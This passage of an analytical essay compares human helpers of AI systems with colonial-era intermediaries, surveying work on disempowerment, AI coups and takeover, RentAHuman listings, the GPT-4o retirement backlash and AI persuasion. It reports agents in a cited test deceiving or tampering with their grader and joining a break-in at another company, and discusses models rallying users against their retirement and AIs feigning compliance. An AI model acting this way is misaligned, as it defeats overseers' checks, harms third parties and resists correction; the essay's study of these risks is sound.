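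Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue instead that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people in order to function. For example, about 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour. If AI systems did most of the work, firms would have little reason to pay wages, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. A manager who replaces his staff with AI because his competitors have done so is not serving an AI system's aims, even if he makes people in general less powerful.

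Robinson explained what foreign powers had to give local people because they needed their help. Kulveit and colleagues ask what people could still demand if nobody needed them. There is a small precedent in China, where compradors lost much of their bargaining power once foreign firms could manage without them and switched to direct dealing. Several of Swire's former compradors became salaried managers, but in the AI scenario people would face competition from machines for those jobs too.

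*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also starts from dependence on other people. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a government needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove this obstacle. In this scenario, the patron is a human and the AI systems are the intermediaries.

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets such coups aside to consider AI systems that seize power for themselves. He distinguishes three things people might lose: control over what they do, the ability to build good lives, and humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. One loss can occur without the others. Many Egyptians under Cromer could farm and trade in reasonable security, but had almost no say in who governed them.

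### People who work for software

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents and people post paid tasks for human workers. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a gimmick. It cites an early listing in which an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. At about the same time, the site claimed to have more than 81,000 workers but only around 80 active agents, according to The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*.

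*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so AI agents did not necessarily write these listings. Programs can also post through the ordinary web page, so the researchers could have missed some agents. The site's own labels did not help identify agents, since they described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 who had used the software channels.

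For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected listings on 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found 779 that advertised a task. The poster was labelled as human in 676 of these, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31. Three-quarters of the agents' listings required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of the humans' listings. This would fit with agents hiring people for what software cannot do. But the agents' 72 listings appeared under only 20 names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, so a few busy posters could explain much of the difference. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, also says that evidence from other sites and dates is needed before generalising.

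The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to find work on the site. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. He also accepted a job putting up flyers, but the flyers were not ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and The Decoder reports that every task was advertising for AI startups.

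The publicity around Adi was for a startup, so Adi's persistence does not show an AI system pursuing its own aim. The studies of listings do not show this either. Mehta and Deshkumar found two accounts whose listings looked like the work of agents acting alone, but could not rule out that a person was behind them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Other people have acted on behalf of an AI model without pay. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and users protested under the tag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would also end software developers' access to GPT-4o.

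*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the movement's posts by subject. Of the posts it could classify, 6,262 (about 11 per cent) discussed collective action and 8,548 described users' experiences with the model. Some users had practical reasons to protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that they had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and fitting it into their work, and lost the benefit when OpenAI removed it. Others wrote as if someone had taken away a trusted colleague.

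*Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. This would help a model that was trying to stay in service, but a company could produce the same attachment by accident when it trains a model to please people. People also campaign to save railway lines, which can't recruit supporters. The protest over GPT-4o's retirement shows that a model can have loyal defenders, but not that it sought them. Some members of the Filiki Eteria thought they were acting for the tsar, who had not asked them to revolt. A user who campaigns because he believes GPT-4o wants to survive may be making a similar mistake.

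### How well AI systems persuade

An AI system that did want helpers might be able to persuade people to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted less than about 14 minutes.

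The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but did not become clearly more persuasive.

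The debaters caught up when the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its replies to about 51 words, instead of the usual 294, so its advantage seems to have come largely from supplying more information faster. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI did not choose the proposals or the charity, and the researchers instructed it to persuade. The study therefore measures its skill at persuasion and is not evidence that it had an aim of its own. Donating after a short conversation is also a much smaller commitment than serving for years as a comprador or signing a treaty that one's neighbours hate.

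### What the helpers supply and receive

The four questions about intermediaries were what they supplied, what they received, what held them to their patrons and what they could do if they left. What an intermediary supplies depends on what the patron lacks, and an AI agent lacks different things from a European merchant or envoy.

| | European merchant or envoy | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Usually needed an interpreter | Can write in most major languages |
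| Local knowledge | Did not know whose credit was good | Can use what people have published, but not what they keep to themselves |
| Physical reach | Often could not buy inland | Needs a person or a machine to act for it |
| Legal standing | Could often use his own consul's court | Has none of its own |
| Authority | Could seldom make local people obey | Has only what a person or company gives it |

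An AI agent therefore has little use for a dragoman. It could still use a comprador's private knowledge that a dealer was about to fail, but the tasks on RentAHuman mostly require much less. They are closest to the work of the Chinese agents who went inland to buy tea because foreigners could not easily go themselves.

The workers also receive much less. The median payment in February was $25, and the agent offered nothing like the legal protection that made a consul valuable to an Ottoman protégé, for whom he could argue with the customs house. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so an unpaid worker may not know whether to sue its developer, the owner of the account or the website. When the lawyer signed up from Iran, he learned that the site's tasks were not available there.

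The tie between worker and agent is weak too. The website holds the payment until the worker has finished, and many people who post jobs ask for evidence. YeckehZaare found requests for photographs in 37 per cent of the listings and for proof of identity in 31 per cent. A Swire manager could demand a surety and inspect the warehouse, but someone who hires a stranger for one errand may have only a photograph as evidence.

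A worker can leave at any time but is easy to replace. In February the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 listings had places for 12,049, or one place for every 45 workers. In terms of the earlier inequality, the worker's reward is small and he gets no protection, but he may have no better offer that day.

The GPT-4o campaigners are harder to classify. They supplied public pressure without needing orders, and they received a service they valued. In this respect they resemble the Latin American merchants who defended free trade because they made their living from it. But the merchants' trade also enriched Britain, whereas nobody has shown that GPT-4o benefited.

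### Would a stronger party trade or take?

Two economic models examine how AI systems might treat people if they did have aims, or at least behaved as if they did. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI system far more capable than humans that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it. The AI system's payoffs are ranked

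S > E > −P

where S is its gain from unpunished theft, E is its gain from trade and P is its loss if the humans punish it. The humans will punish theft only if this costs them less than putting up with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, E is 6 and P is 5, and that the humans lose 8 if the AI system steals the zinc. If they can recover the zinc and punish the thief by giving up 3, they will do so. The AI system can foresee this, so it trades. If they would have to give up 12, they will accept the loss of 8 instead, so the AI system steals.

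Thompson then considers humans who cannot punish the AI system. If they can move to a rival system, the first has to limit what it takes, much as consuls had to limit their fees when merchants could switch protectors. If there is no rival, a patient AI system will still leave people enough to go on producing, because it can take a share every year. If the system has no lasting interest in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to live on, so that it has to pay in advance for anything more. The worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the AI system nor leave it, and that the system ignores the future.

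This is reassuring only while people produce something the AI system cannot obtain more cheaply without them. If it can mine its own zinc, their threat to stop working gives them little leverage. Even a patient patron can misjudge how much to take. The European powers had a long-term interest in Egypt's revenue, but they pressed the khedive until his government could no longer protect that revenue.

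*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models "lineages" of AI systems, each made up of many running copies that share the same underlying model and equipment. In each generation, a copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to make more copies, and its lineage passes on this tendency. The paper does not assume that AI systems plan anything. Because the copies share equipment, a single failure can stop them all, and people then choose which ones to restore.

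Suppose that quiet generations alternate with failures, using invented numbers. In a quiet generation, a selfish copy leaves four successors and a helpful one leaves one. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and no selfish ones. An entirely selfish lineage dies out at the first failure, and an entirely helpful one never grows. A lineage of 300 in which two-thirds are helpful grows to 600 in the quiet generation. Two-thirds of those are helpful again, so 400 survive the failure. This mixture grows faster than any other, even though no copy has decided to cooperate.

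If people cannot tell the copies apart and restore half of each kind, the selfish lineage does best, because helping no longer earns any protection. It also does best if selfish copies can fully restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find that helpfulness requires people to judge the copies fairly accurately and the copies to keep depending on people to restore them. Natural selection can also undermine human judgement, because checking which copies were helpful takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Harsh penalties do not easily fix this, since they can favour AI systems that only appear to comply.

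People in this model have something like a consul's power to withdraw protection, and they lose it when the AI systems no longer need them. They could also unknowingly help a selfish lineage spread. This resembles the claim about unknowing helpers, but the lineage needs no aims, just as a weed needs none when a gardener mistakes it for a flower. Lo and Zhao derive these results from their assumptions and have not measured such selection in real AI systems.

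### The missing patron

A sceptic can accept both models and still object that nobody has shown that an AI patron has interests of its own. Startups wanted advertising, researchers wanted to measure persuasion, and GPT-4o's users wanted their model back. A person who carries a sign for a company's AI agent may be working for the company rather than the agent.

Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power without limit, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He takes seriously the opposing argument that money and control would help a system reach almost any goal. But he concludes that the most radical losses of human power would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting them is speculative.

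The strongest recent evidence against the sceptic concerns what AI agents did among themselves. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents. Many of them tried to understand, deceive or tamper with the system that was grading them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. These agents clearly did more than carry out their instructions. But trying to get a good grade is not the same as having a lasting aim that people could serve, and Lo and Zhao mention no human helpers.

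Better evidence requires cases where an agent's goals differed from its owner's, just as a boycott reveals more about a comprador's loyalties than an ordinary sale does. If a company cancelled a project and its agent kept hiring people for it, the sceptic would have to explain why. RentAHuman's public listings could not reveal such a case because, as YeckehZaare points out, their labels do not show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it.
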